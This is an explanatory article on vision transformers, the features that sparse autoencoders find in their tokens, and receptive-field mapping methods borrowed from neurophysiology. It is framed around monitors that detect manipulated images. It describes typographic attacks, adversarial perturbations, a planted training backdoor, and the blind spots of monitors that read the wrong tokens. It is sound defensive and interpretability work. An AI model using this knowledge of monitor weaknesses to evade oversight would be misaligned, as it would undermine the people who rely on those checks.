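# Where features fire in vision transformers: patches, the class token and the monitoring of manipulated images

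## What are tokens and dictionary features in a vision transformer?

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes all the vectors together through a stack of layers. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, which by then dominated language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. Vision transformers now process images in many larger systems, including vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images.

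An attacker can fool such systems with an altered image. One proposed safeguard is a monitor, a second program that reads the network's internal activity and flags anything that looks wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents one such monitor, SAEgis, which splits a vision-language model's internal activity into components called features and picks out those relevant to an attack. Anyone who builds a monitor has to decide which of the network's vectors it should read. A vision transformer can hold 257 vectors in every layer for one ordinary photograph. A feature may be active on one of them, on most of them, or only on the vector that belongs to no part of the picture, so a monitor that reads the wrong vectors can miss a manipulation that shows clearly in others in the same layer.

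### From pixels to tokens

A vision transformer with patches 14 pixels wide divides a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches, in a 16 by 16 grid. In general, an image of height $H$ and width $W$ yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches of side $P$. Each patch in the example holds 588 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each of its 196 pixels. A learned matrix, the same for every patch, converts these into a vector of fixed length, 768 numbers in the "Base" size of the network and 1,024 in the "Large". To form the patch token, the network adds a learned position vector to this vector, because nothing else in its input records where on the grid the patch came from.

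The model adds one more vector, the class token, to the 256 patch vectors. The class token belongs to no patch and starts with the same values for every image, which the network learned in training. It gathers information about the whole image as it passes through the layers, and its final state often serves as the model's output.

Every token keeps its own vector from the first layer to the last, and each layer adds something to it:

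$$z' = z + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')).$$

Layer normalization (LN) rescales each vector, multi-head self-attention (MSA) mixes tokens, and the MLP, a small network, works on each token separately. A token's vector after layer 11 is its starting vector plus everything the first 11 layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they usually look for features there.

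Self-attention works as follows. Each token $i$ produces three shorter vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The network compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

where $D_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The sum runs over all 257 tokens, so a patch in the top left corner can take in content from the bottom right corner in the very first layer. The older convolutional networks do not allow this, because each of their early units receives input from a small window of the image and nothing else. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far attention reaches in practice. A layer runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side. Some heads already spread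 their weight over most of the image in the lowest layers, others stayed close to home, and the average distance grew with depth. The name "patch token" therefore records where a vector started. Deep in the network, much of its content may have come from somewhere else.

### How CLIP and DINOv2 learn

Much of the research on features in vision transformers concerns two pretrained networks, or backbones. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of them, OpenAI's CLIP, which has an image network and a text network and learned from 400 million images with accompanying text. Each training step takes 32,768 image-text pairs and pushes each image's vector toward the vector of its own text and away from those of all the other texts. In the vision-transformer versions, the image's vector comes from the class token,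 so the training never scores the patch tokens directly.

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained Meta's model of that name on 142 million images without any text. They used two copies of the network, a student and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. One part of the training teaches the student to match its class token for one crop of an image to the teacher's class token for a different crop. Another part hides some patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's patch tokens at the hidden positions. DINOv2's patch tokens, unlike CLIP's, are therefore trained directly to describe their own piece of the picture, so findings about one backbone may not apply to the other. Newer work has moved to later models, such as DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 in *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026).

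### High-norm tokens and registers

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 2% of the patch tokens in large vision transformers leave the network with vectors roughly ten times longer than normal. These are called high-norm tokens, because a vector's norm is its length. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had norms below 100, and 2.37% had norms above 150, the cutoff for a high-norm token. These tokens tend to come from patches that closely resemble their neighbours, such as plain background, and they appear to hold information about the whole image.

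Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* that the earlier definition did not distinguish tokens with long vectors (high-norm tokens) from tokens to which the class token gives a lot of attention weight. In the second-largest DINOv2 model, they found heavily attended tokens with vectors of ordinary length. They also found high-norm tokens in small models, so model size alone does not explain them.

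Darcet and colleagues proposed a remedy, the register token, which is an extra learned token that, like the class token, belongs to no patch. The model discards it at the output. When they trained models with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. They used four registers, which brings the total for the example image to 261 tokens. A register can also be added to a model that is already trained. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high-norm tokens in one CLIP-type model to fewer than ten neurons in a single layer, then redirected the activity of such neurons into an added token that started as all zeros.

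A monitor can distinguish a register from a patch by position, because each register has its own slot in the sequence. A high-norm token sits on the patch grid, so a monitor that uses position alone will treat it as an ordinary patch.

### Splitting a token into features

The individual numbers in a token's vector are hard to interpret, because each one tends to go up for several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used the standard form. For a token vector $x$ with $d$ entries, an encoder computes $n$ feature strengths, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

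$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. Column $k$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $k$, and $f_k(x)$ is the strength of that feature on this token. The dictionary has many more features than the vector has numbers. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, used 49,152 features for CLIP vectors of 768 numbers.

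Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all feature strengths, and it drives most of them to zero; $\lambda$ sets how hard it pushes. The penalty has a side effect, though. It charges for strength as such, so it also shrinks the features that ought to be strong. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this in their work on language models with a top-k rule, which keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero:

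$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big).$$

The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and the researcher picks the number of active features directly.

Sparse dictionaries vary widely in how many features they activate on each token. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, allowed eight active features per token out of 32,000 on DINOv2. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, counted 300 to 700 on each patch token of CLIP with an L1-type dictionary. Two monitors on the same backbone could therefore receive very different sets of active features.

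The rebuilt vector also never matches the original exactly. The dictionary of Fel and colleagues accounts for a little over 88% of the variation in DINOv2's tokens, and a monitor that uses only features misses any information in the remainder. The missing part can affect a model's performance. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's internal vectors with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, its text prediction fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

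### Activation maps

The autoencoder processes one token at a time. Running it on all the patch tokens of the example image gives 256 numbers for each feature, one per patch, showing how strongly the feature fires there. Most of these numbers are usually zero. They form the feature's activation map when arranged on the 16 by 16 grid. Running the autoencoder on the class token as well gives one more number for each feature, which has no position on the grid.

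Lim and colleagues worked this way on a CLIP model with 196 patch tokens and a class token. They overlaid each map on the photograph as a soft mask, so that strongly active patches stood out. On a patch showing a dog's nose, for instance, they found an active feature whose most typical images also showed dogs' noses. They scored each image by counting the patches on which the feature's activation exceeded a small threshold.

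The extra number for the class token is meaningful only if the dictionary was trained on class tokens too. Lim and colleagues trained theirs on every token, while Stevens and colleagues used only patch tokens. Gu and colleagues trained separate dictionaries for the two kinds of token. A class-token feature in their set-up has no activation map, so they trace it back to patch features through gradients, which measure how small changes in the patch tokens would change the class-token feature.

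A map also shows where a feature is active, but not what it represents. Gu and colleagues show two features that are active on nearly the same images and regions, although one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density.

### Three meanings of "local"

Researchers often describe a feature as local, which can mean at least three different things. A feature for dogs' ears is a realistic example, because *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports DINOv2 features for the ears of animals, and separate ones for a rabbit's ears, body, face and paws.

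Suppose the ears of a spaniel cover six of the 256 patches, and the feature fires only on those six. The feature is then local, meaning that it fires on few patches in one image. Many features in early layers fire on even fewer patches, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes some that fire on a single patch.

Across thousands of dog photographs, the ear feature fires almost anywhere on the grid, because ears appear in different places. It is therefore not local by position, meaning that it does not keep to the same positions across images. Fel and colleagues checked every feature in their dictionary for this kind of locality over 1.4 million images. Most had no preferred position, but some fired only on the left side or only along the bottom. A left-side feature could fire on dozens of patches at once, so it would be local by position but not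 by number of patches.

A feature's evidence is the pixels that make it fire, and these can lie outside the patches where it fires. A flap of brown fur might be a dog's ear or the corner of a cushion, and the network may need the eyes and muzzle to tell which. If covering the dog's face but not its ear stops the feature from firing at the ear, its evidence was spread over the head, even though its activation map showed only six patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found a more extreme case in CLIP. A feature they labelled "Despair" was strongest on a patch of background floor, but the pixels driving it showed spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They call the driving region the effective receptive field. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), a longer study along the same lines, reports that this separation is common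 in deeper layers.

A feature can also fire across a wide area because of a single object. Fel and colleagues describe "Elsewhere" features, which fire across much of a picture except on the main object, such as a rabbit, and stop firing when that object is removed. Finding a feature active on a patch therefore shows where the network carries a signal, but a monitor needs a separate test to identify which pixels caused it.

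### Two kinds of manipulation

A typographic attack adds written words to an image to make the model label the image with those words. Joseph and colleagues give the example of an ordinary photograph with "tiger" written across it. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of sentences such as "A photo of a tiger" and choosing the closest, and the added word can make that sentence the closest.

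An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, often too small for people to notice, that an attacker computes to change the model's output. For example, an attacker with access to the model could calculate whether slightly brightening or darkening each pixel in a picture of a cat raises the score for "bus". Changing every pixel accordingly, by a few brightness levels out of 255, can make the model label the picture a bus while a person still sees the same cat. This kind of perturbation slightly changes all 256 patches, whereas the written word covers only a few, which are easy to identify by eye.

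## How do neurophysiologists map a receptive field, and does the method carry over?

To map a neuron's receptive field, neurophysiologists show patterns to an animal, or to an isolated piece of retina, and record the neuron's spikes, the brief electrical pulses it sends to other cells. The receptive field is the region where a pattern can change the neuron's spike rate. Ringach and Shapley (2004), in *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology*, trace the idea in vision to H. K. Hartline, who in 1940 flashed spots of light on a frog's retina and marked the area from which he could make a single cell fire. Hartline knew that a bigger or brighter spot gave a larger area. A spot a hundred times brighter might give a field ten times larger, so a map made this way depends on the stimulus as well as the cell.

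### Averaging what came before each spike

Reverse correlation replaces the single spot with a stream of random pictures. In the purest version, called white noise, every pixel gets a new random brightness at every step, independently of the others. The experimenter collects the pictures that came just before each spike and averages them. Pixels that don't affect the cell's firing average out to grey, while those that do come out brighter or darker.

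According to Ringach and Shapley, Erich Sutter probably made the first such map of a cortical cell, in 1975. He recorded the position of a dot on one tape and the spikes of a cat neuron on another, then played the tapes back with a delay between them. Each spike triggered a camera, so the film did the averaging. In 1987 Jones and Palmer flashed small bars at random places in the receptive fields of cells in the cat's primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process input from the eyes. They used the stimulus shown 50 milliseconds before each spike to obtain spatial maps for simple cells, which respond to an edge or bar at a particular angle and place.

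Written out, the spike-triggered average is

$$a = \frac{\sum_t r_t\, s_t}{\sum_t r_t},$$

where $s_t$ is the stimulus at step $t$, as a list of pixel values with the mean subtracted, and $r_t$ is the number of spikes that followed it. The method is "reverse" only because the experimenter starts from a spike and looks back in time. Starting from the stimulus and looking forward gives the same sum, but it wastes effort on all the moments with no spike.

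A dictionary feature has no spikes, but its strength can replace $r_t$. *Predictive Feedback Can Account for Biphasic Responses in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* tried both versions on simulated neurons, with 50,000 noise pictures. Counting any activity above zero as a spike produced maps similar to those from weighting each picture by the unit's activation.

### Why the average recovers a filter

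Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, gives a short proof that the average measures something definite. Suppose a cell adds up the pixels with fixed weights $w$ and then passes the total through some function $N$, which may include a threshold or a ceiling:

$$R(s) = N(w \cdot s).$$

The weights $w$ are the cell's linear filter, and their layout in space is its receptive field. Reflecting any stimulus $s$ across the line through $w$ gives a second stimulus $s^*$ of the same length, so the two are equally likely to appear if the noise has the same distribution in all directions. They also have the same total $w \cdot s$, so the cell responds to them equally. Their sum lies along $w$ because their components perpendicular to $w$ cancel. Every stimulus has such a partner, so the whole average must point along $w$. The proof doesn't require knowing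 $N$.

A toy unit makes this concrete. Let an image have four pixels, each an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance one, and let the unit respond with

$$r = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2).$$

The average response is $1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56$. The average of $x_1 r$ is 0.5, the average of $x_2 r$ is −0.5, and the corresponding averages for the other two pixels are zero. Dividing these by the average response gives a response-weighted average of about (0.89, −0.89, 0, 0). The map correctly shows that the unit compares the first two pixels and ignores the rest, even though the unit outputs zero half of the time.

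Chichilnisky applied the method to macaque ganglion cells, the output cells of the retina. For one cell, the average picture 45 milliseconds before a spike had a bright spot with a weak dark ring around it. Further back in time, this pattern faded, and it was gone by about 200 milliseconds before the spike, so the cell's firing depended only on pictures shown after that point.

Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues show in *Spike-triggered neural characterization* that, for a cell with one filter, the spike-triggered average is unbiased if two conditions hold. The stimuli must be spherically symmetric, meaning that any two stimuli of equal length are equally likely, and the cell's nonlinearity must shift the mean of the stimuli that precede spikes. Gaussian white noise is spherically symmetric, but sparse noise, which changes one pixel at a time, is not. In their simulation of a cell with an S-shaped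 response, sparse noise biased the estimated filter toward a single pixel, and more data would not have corrected the error.

Correlated stimuli cause a different problem, which is easier to repair. Suppose a unit responds to pixel 1 alone, but pixel 2 tends to have a similar brightness, with a correlation of 0.8. The average then has weights in the ratio 1 to 0.8, and pixel 2 seems to matter. Multiplying by the inverse of the stimulus covariance matrix $C$ removes the false weight:

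$$a_{\text{white}} = C^{-1} a .$$

Here the correction turns (1, 0.8) back into a multiple of (1, 0). This whitened average is equivalent to an ordinary linear regression of the response on the pixels. Schwartz and colleagues show that it works for Gaussian stimuli with any covariance. With photographs, whitening corrects for the strong correlations between neighbouring pixels, but not for the fact that photographs aren't Gaussian.

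### When the average is blank

Some units respond to a pattern and to its photographic negative alike. The simplest has the response

$$r = x_1^2 .$$

This unit responds equally to a bright and a dark first pixel, so the two cancel and its response-weighted average is zero at every pixel, as if it had no receptive field. The response-weighted mean square of each pixel, its second moment, does reveal the field. It is 3 for $x_1$, because strong responses go with extreme values of that pixel, of either sign, and 1 for every other pixel, the same as in the raw noise.

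Spike-triggered covariance extends this to all directions at once:

$$\hat{C} = \frac{\sum_t r_t\,(s_t - a)(s_t - a)^{\mathsf T}}{\sum_t r_t}.$$

The analyst looks for the directions (the eigenvectors of $\hat{C}$) in which the stimuli before spikes vary much more, or much less, than the raw stimuli. A direction with more variation usually excites the cell, and one with less usually suppresses it.

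Complex cells in V1 need this analysis. Like simple cells, they prefer an edge or bar at a certain angle, but they respond whether it is bright or dark and tolerate small shifts in its position. The standard model squares the outputs of two filters and adds them. Schwartz and colleagues simulated such a cell with 50,000 stimuli of 48 numbers each, which produced 4,298 spikes. The stimuli that triggered spikes had an average close to zero and without structure, but their covariance had two directions with clearly raised variance, which spanned the same space as the model's two filters.

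The recovered directions may not be the filters that the cell uses. Any rotation of the two directions would describe the complex cell equally well, and sampling error can hide directions with weak effects. Covariance analysis also has stricter stimulus requirements, because its guarantee holds only for a Gaussian distribution. When Schwartz and colleagues tested a simulated cell with binary noise, in which each pixel is either fully bright or fully dark, the analysis found two real suppressive filters and two spurious ones.

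Dictionary features could easily have the same symmetry as complex cells. A feature that fired equally on black lettering and white lettering would produce a blank average, and a researcher who computed only that average might conclude that the feature did not respond to the text.

### The surround

The closest biological parallel to context effects in a transformer is the surround beyond the classical receptive field. In V1 the classical field is the region where a stimulus can make the cell fire on its own. A stimulus in the wider region around it produces no spikes by itself, yet it can change the response to something in the centre. A bar that excites the cell strongly on an empty screen often excites it much less when similar bars fill the area around it. (The dark ring in Chichilnisky's ganglion cell is a different thing. Light there acts on the cell directly, with the opposite sign,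 and so it forms part of the linear filter.)

Physiologists often model this kind of suppression as division. A toy version is

$$r = \frac{\max(0,\,x_1)}{1 + x_3^2},$$

where $x_1$ is the centre and $x_3$ the surround. The response-weighted average is about 1.25 on the first pixel and exactly zero on the third, so the average misses the surround completely. The second moment along $x_3$ falls from 1 to about 0.53, because the unit responds best when the surround is quiet. Schwartz and colleagues found the same signature in a larger simulated cell with division: two directions of unusually low variance.

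Noise can be a poor stimulus for driving a surround. *Spatial scale of receptive fields in the visual sector of the cat* reports maps of 177 neurons in the cat's thalamus, a relay between the eye and the cortex, made with checkerboards whose squares had independent Gaussian brightness. According to the study, this stimulus lacks the spatial coherence needed for strong surround responses. Independent bright and dark squares mostly cancel out over a wide area.

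The "roaring face" feature that Han and colleagues describe in CLIP depends on context in a similar way, since it needs eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. But a surround adjusts a response that something in the centre has caused, whereas attention in a transformer can make a feature fire at one patch because of something elsewhere in the picture. The "Despair" feature, for example, fired on bare floor because there were pills in another part of the image.

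### White noise on image classifiers

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied reverse correlation to artificial networks before anyone was training sparse autoencoders on vision transformers. They mostly studied small convolutional networks. In one experiment, they trained a network to recognise the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset with 99.2% accuracy, then showed it a million images of white noise. The network had to assign each image to a digit. They then averaged the noise images assigned to each digit to get a template for that digit. Psychologists call such a template a classification image when the answers come from a person.

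The templates for 0 to 7 looked like the digits. To measure how much information the templates held, Borji and Lin used them as a crude classifier, giving each test digit the label of its best-matching template. This was right 25.8% of the time, against 10% by chance. Templates from a logistic regression, which has only one layer of weights, did not look like digits but reached 47.6%. That fits the theory, since a single-layer model is much closer to Chichilnisky's than a network with several layers is. Averaging the real training images of each digit gave 63.1%, which is better than the templates recovered from a million noise images.

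The noise also fell very unevenly across the classes, with most of it classified as the digit 8. The imbalance was much worse on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, where Borji and Lin used a million samples of structured noise instead of white noise. They built this noise from small striped patterns, with statistics taken from real images. The best network, ResNet-152, gave templates that classified photographs with 0.18% accuracy, against 0.1% by chance. It assigned no noise images to 564 of the classes, and two other networks assigned none to 999. These empty classes had no template, because each template is an average of the noise images assigned to its class.

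The ImageNet test was harsh because the noise images were 32 pixels wide, while the networks had trained on images 224 pixels wide. Borji and Lin expected better results with more samples and a matching resolution. But the empty classes point to a problem that matching the resolution may not fix, because a unit that detects a particular kind of bird is unlikely to respond to noise.

In one experiment on manipulated images, they put a small x-shaped mark in the corner of half of the zeros in a training set and relabelled those zeros as ones. The trained network classified clean digits almost perfectly but misclassified every marked zero. When they computed the noise templates, a strong spot appeared where the mark would go. The method can therefore help audit a model for a flaw planted during training, but it cannot detect whether a particular image has been altered.

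### Gratings and gradients in vision transformers

No study seems to have applied classical reverse correlation to the dictionary features of a vision transformer, though the field is so new that one could easily have gone unnoticed. Two studies from 2026 come close in different ways.

Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, borrowed the physiologists' tuning curve, which plots a cell's response against one property of the stimulus. They showed frozen vision transformers striped patches called gratings, at 36 angles, four phases and five stripe widths, and measured how strongly each dictionary feature preferred one angle. They combined the responses to the four phases by squaring them, averaging them and taking the square root, much as the standard model of a complex cell does. Selective features were most common in the early layers. Their tuning curves were typically 15 to 40 degrees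 wide, matching those of V1 neurons.

The gratings drive some features, and those features' responses make sense in physiological terms. But Mohan and colleagues averaged each feature over all the patch tokens before measuring anything. Averaging suits a question about angle, but it discards all information about where in the image a feature fires.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, mapped receptive fields in small vision transformers with four to six layers. They trained the networks on simulated retinal waves, the bursts of activity that sweep across an animal's retina before birth, to give similar vectors to frames that occurred close together in time. To map a layer's receptive field, they averaged all the numbers in the patch tokens at the centre of the grid and computed the gradient of that average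 with respect to the input pixels. The spread of the gradient over the image gave the size of the field.

In the trained networks this size grew from layer to layer, as it does along the visual pathway of a newborn animal. It hardly grew in untrained networks, or in networks given the same frames in scrambled order. Every token can attend to every other in all of these networks, so the difference comes from what they learned. The result describes whole layers rather than individual features, because Pandey and colleagues averaged all the numbers in each token. They also removed the class token before they began, and tested the fields on 29 frames of a single rotating object.

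Gradients and reverse correlation are more closely related than they look. For Gaussian white noise of unit variance, a result known as Stein's lemma states that

$$\mathbb{E}[\,s\, r(s)\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,\nabla r(s)\,].$$

The left side is the numerator of the spike-triggered average, and the right side is the gradient averaged over noise images. For the toy unit $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, the gradient is (1, −1, 0, 0) half of the time and zero otherwise, so it averages to (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0), as before. Unlike the classical method, Pandey and colleagues take gradients on pictures of an object, where the network behaves more as it normally would. They also drop the sign of each gradient before measuring its spread, so a unit like $x_1^2$, whose gradients cancel in the classical average, still appears on the map.

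### Why pixel noise suits dictionary features badly

A vision transformer is in some ways ideal for receptive-field mapping, although its features make the method difficult to apply. Its response to an image stays the same however often the image is shown, and a researcher can record every feature on every token at once.

Features fire rarely. In the DINOv2 dictionary of Fel and colleagues, eight of 32,000 features are active at each patch, so the average feature fires at any one patch position on about one image in 4,000. Features can fire even more rarely on the class token. In one dictionary that Joseph and colleagues trained on an early layer of CLIP, about 250 features were active on the average token, but fewer than four on the class token.

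The number of pixels is also a problem. Estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of spikes per unknown, and Schwartz and colleagues give a working rule from V1 of at least 100 spikes per unknown. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so by that rule one feature would need about 15 million firings. At one firing per 4,000 images, that would take 60 billion images. Pooling all 256 patch positions would reduce this to roughly 235 million, but only if the feature behaves the same way wherever its object appears, which shifted crops of the image can test. The rule comes from noisy neurons, and a network without noise in its responses may need fewer firings per unknown, though it would have to need far fewer for the experiment to be practical.

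These figures assume that noise sets off a feature as often as photographs do, which is doubtful. Physiologists meet the same difficulty as they move up the visual system. Some cells in V2, the area after V1, respond to angles, arcs and crossing lines, and Ringach and Shapley expect these cells to respond very poorly to white noise. A feature for a spaniel's ear is more specialised than a cell that responds to arcs. In a dictionary with a top-k rule, something always fires, but the result may resemble Borji and Lin's ImageNet test, with a few features firing for most of the noise and the rest not firing.

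Nonlinearity is a further obstacle. Chichilnisky's proof covers a unit that adds up pixels once and then applies one function to the total. A dictionary feature in a late layer comes after many rounds of attention, whose weights depend on the picture. Under a top-k rule, whether a feature fires also depends on how strong the other features are. A small set of pixel filters may not be able to describe such a feature, and covariance analysis can handle several filters but not hundreds.

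Physiologists who study higher areas often use photographs instead. *Computational Identification of Receptive Fields* (2013) reviews ways to adapt the average and the covariance to natural stimuli, which drive neurons robustly throughout the sensory pathways. Schwartz and colleagues describe a V1 study that found the same main filters with far fewer presentations of natural images than of noise, although the natural images also produced false filters. The choice of stimulus can also affect which cells a study finds. *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* reports few or no cat neurons with the very narrow tuning that gratings had revealed in macaques. The difference might be due to the species, or such cells might respond poorly to natural images.

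Photographs would certainly activate dictionary features, but averaging the photographs pixel by pixel would tell a researcher little about most of those features. Spaniels' ears, for example, vary in colour and angle, so averaging them produces a brown smudge.

### Averaging random masks

Researchers can keep the averaging step if they stop using random pixels as stimuli. Ringach and Shapley call the general idea subspace reverse correlation, which draws random stimuli from a limited family that the cell is known to respond to. With gratings instead of white noise, they could map a V1 cell within 10 to 15 minutes.

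For a vision transformer, a suitable family is one photograph with random patches hidden. Take a picture of a spaniel in which the ear feature fires on a certain patch. For each trial, keep each of the 256 patches with probability $p$ and replace the others with plain grey. Let $m_i$ be 1 if patch $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and let $r$ be the strength of the feature on the chosen patch token. After many trials, compute

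$$b_i = \frac{\sum_t r_t\,(m_{i,t} - p)}{\sum_t r_t}.$$

This has the same form as the spike-triggered average, with the mask replacing the noise picture. It has 256 unknowns instead of the pixel version's 150,528, so by the rule of 100 firings per unknown, it needs 25,600 firings. The same set of masked images can be used for every feature that is active in the photograph.

The result is also easier to interpret than a filter. For independent masks,

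$$\mathbb{E}[\,r\,(m_i - p)\,] = p(1-p)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[\,r \mid m_i = 1\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid m_i = 0\,]\Big).$$

Up to a constant, then, $b_i$ is how much showing patch $i$ changes the feature's average strength. This holds however nonlinear the response is, so it does not depend on Chichilnisky's model. The masks are binary and far from spherically symmetric, which would matter for recovering a linear filter but does not matter for measuring an average difference.

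Suppose the ear feature fires with strength 1 when both an ear patch and a muzzle patch are visible, and otherwise stays at zero. With a random half of the patches visible, showing the ear raises the average strength from 0 to 0.5, and so does showing the muzzle. The other 254 patches make no difference. The activation map, however, would mark only the ear. Attribution methods such as that of Han and colleagues also aim to map the patches that affect a feature, but by other means.

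The mask average cannot distinguish this feature from one that adds 0.5 for the ear and 0.5 for the muzzle. Telling them apart requires looking at pairs of patches, as covariance analysis looks at pairs of pixels. If two patches together add more than the sum of their separate effects, the feature depends on the combination. A grid of 256 patches has 32,640 pairs, so it makes sense to find the patches that matter first and then test pairs among those.

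The choice of $p$ matters too. If half of the patches are hidden, a feature that needs eight particular patches will fire on only one mask in 256, which is a milder form of the silent-unit problem. With nine patches in ten visible, it fires on 43% of the masks, but each patch is then hidden in only a tenth of the trials, so the estimate of the feature's response without that patch is less precise. A network that never saw grey squares in training may also react to the squares themselves.

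Schwartz and colleagues warn that tests with a restricted set of stimuli describe a cell's responses only within that set. A mask map applies to one photograph. It shows that the muzzle patch mattered there, but not whether the muzzle's colour or shape was responsible, or whether the feature would need a muzzle in another picture.

Unlike activation maps, masks work on the class token, which is a clear advantage for monitoring. The strength of a class-token feature changes as patches are hidden or shown, so the same average produces a map of the image for that feature. On a photograph with "tiger" written across it, the map could show whether the lettered patches were driving a given class-token feature. An adversarial perturbation would be harder to find this way, because if every patch contributed a little to the change, none would stand out.

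## Which features belong to patches, the class token or registers?

A researcher can find out which tokens a feature belongs to by running the dictionary over many images and adding up where the feature fires. Fel and colleagues did this for the base-size DINOv2 with four registers, which has 261 tokens per image: 256 patches, the four registers and the class token. They trained one dictionary of 32,000 features on all the tokens and recorded each feature's activity over 1.4 million ImageNet images. Most features had no preferred position. Hundreds fired only on registers, and just one fired only on the class token.

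### Footprint entropy

Fel and colleagues summarised each feature's spread in a single number, its footprint entropy. Let $p_i$ be the share of a feature's total activation, over the whole dataset, that falls on token position $i$. Then

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{261} p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

A feature that always fires on the same token scores 0 bits. A feature that fires evenly across the four registers scores $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, one that fires evenly across half of the patches scores 7, and one that fires evenly across all 256 patches scores 8. The maximum is 8.03 bits, for a feature that fires evenly across all 261 tokens.

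A feature for dogs' ears scores near the top of this scale, even though it fires on only six patches of any one photograph, because dogs appear all over the picture and the total over many photographs covers nearly the whole grid. If every dog in the dataset held its ears in exactly the same place, the feature would score $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits. If ears appeared only in the upper half of photographs, and were spread evenly there, the feature would score 7 bits, the same as a feature that fired on the entire upper half of every image. Footprint entropy measures whether a feature keeps to the same positions across images. It doesn't measure how many patches the feature covers in one image, or whether the feature encodes local detail or broader context, which *Beyond Semantics* (2026) calls its information scope.

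The score can also hide a high concentration of activation on the class token. If a feature has a tenth of its activation on the class token and the rest spread evenly over the patches, the class token gets about 28 times as much as the average patch. Yet the feature scores 7.7 bits, close to the 8 bits it would score if all its activation were spread evenly over the patches. With half of its activation on the class token, it would score 5 bits, the same as a feature spread evenly over the two leftmost columns of the grid. The class token's share of the activation is a better measure for finding features that matter to the class token.

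Features that fire only on one side of the grid also have low scores. Fel and colleagues noticed three position features, marking the left, right and bottom of the image, for another reason: they fired weakly across the entire dataset, whereas nearly all the others fired rarely. This fits the results of a separate test, in which the researchers tried to read each token's position from its vector. They could recover exact grid coordinates up to layer 8 of 12, but accuracy then collapsed, and only a coarse two-dimensional layout survived in the final layers. The class token and the registers remained easy to identify through the last layer.

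### Features for one kind of token

The features that fire only on registers represent properties of the whole image. Fel and colleagues inspected the images that activated these features and found lighting, motion blur, artistic style, lens effects such as wide-angle distortion, and caustics, the bright patterns light makes after passing through water or glass. None of the examples they show corresponds to an object or a region. These labels are people's interpretations of the images, but it is hard to see how a feature for motion blur could belong to one patch.

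The single class-only feature fires on the class token in every image, so it cannot be used to tell images apart. Fel and colleagues link this feature to the learned position vector that the network adds to the class token at the start, and suggest that it works as a kind of ID.

Direct tests show that the class token holds a lot of information, despite having only one feature out of 32,000. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's vectors without changing the network. Its accuracy shows how much of the answer can be read easily from the vectors. Jiang and colleagues trained probes on the large DINOv2 to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and got 85.6% accuracy from the class token and 73.3% from a patch at the centre of the image.

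The count of class-only features misses this information because it excludes features that the class token shares with other tokens. The dictionary activates eight features per token on average. If the class token gets that many, one is the constant ID and the other seven also fire on patches or registers. For example, a dog feature could fire on the class token whenever the image contains a dog, but it would not count as class-only because it also fires on the dog's patches.

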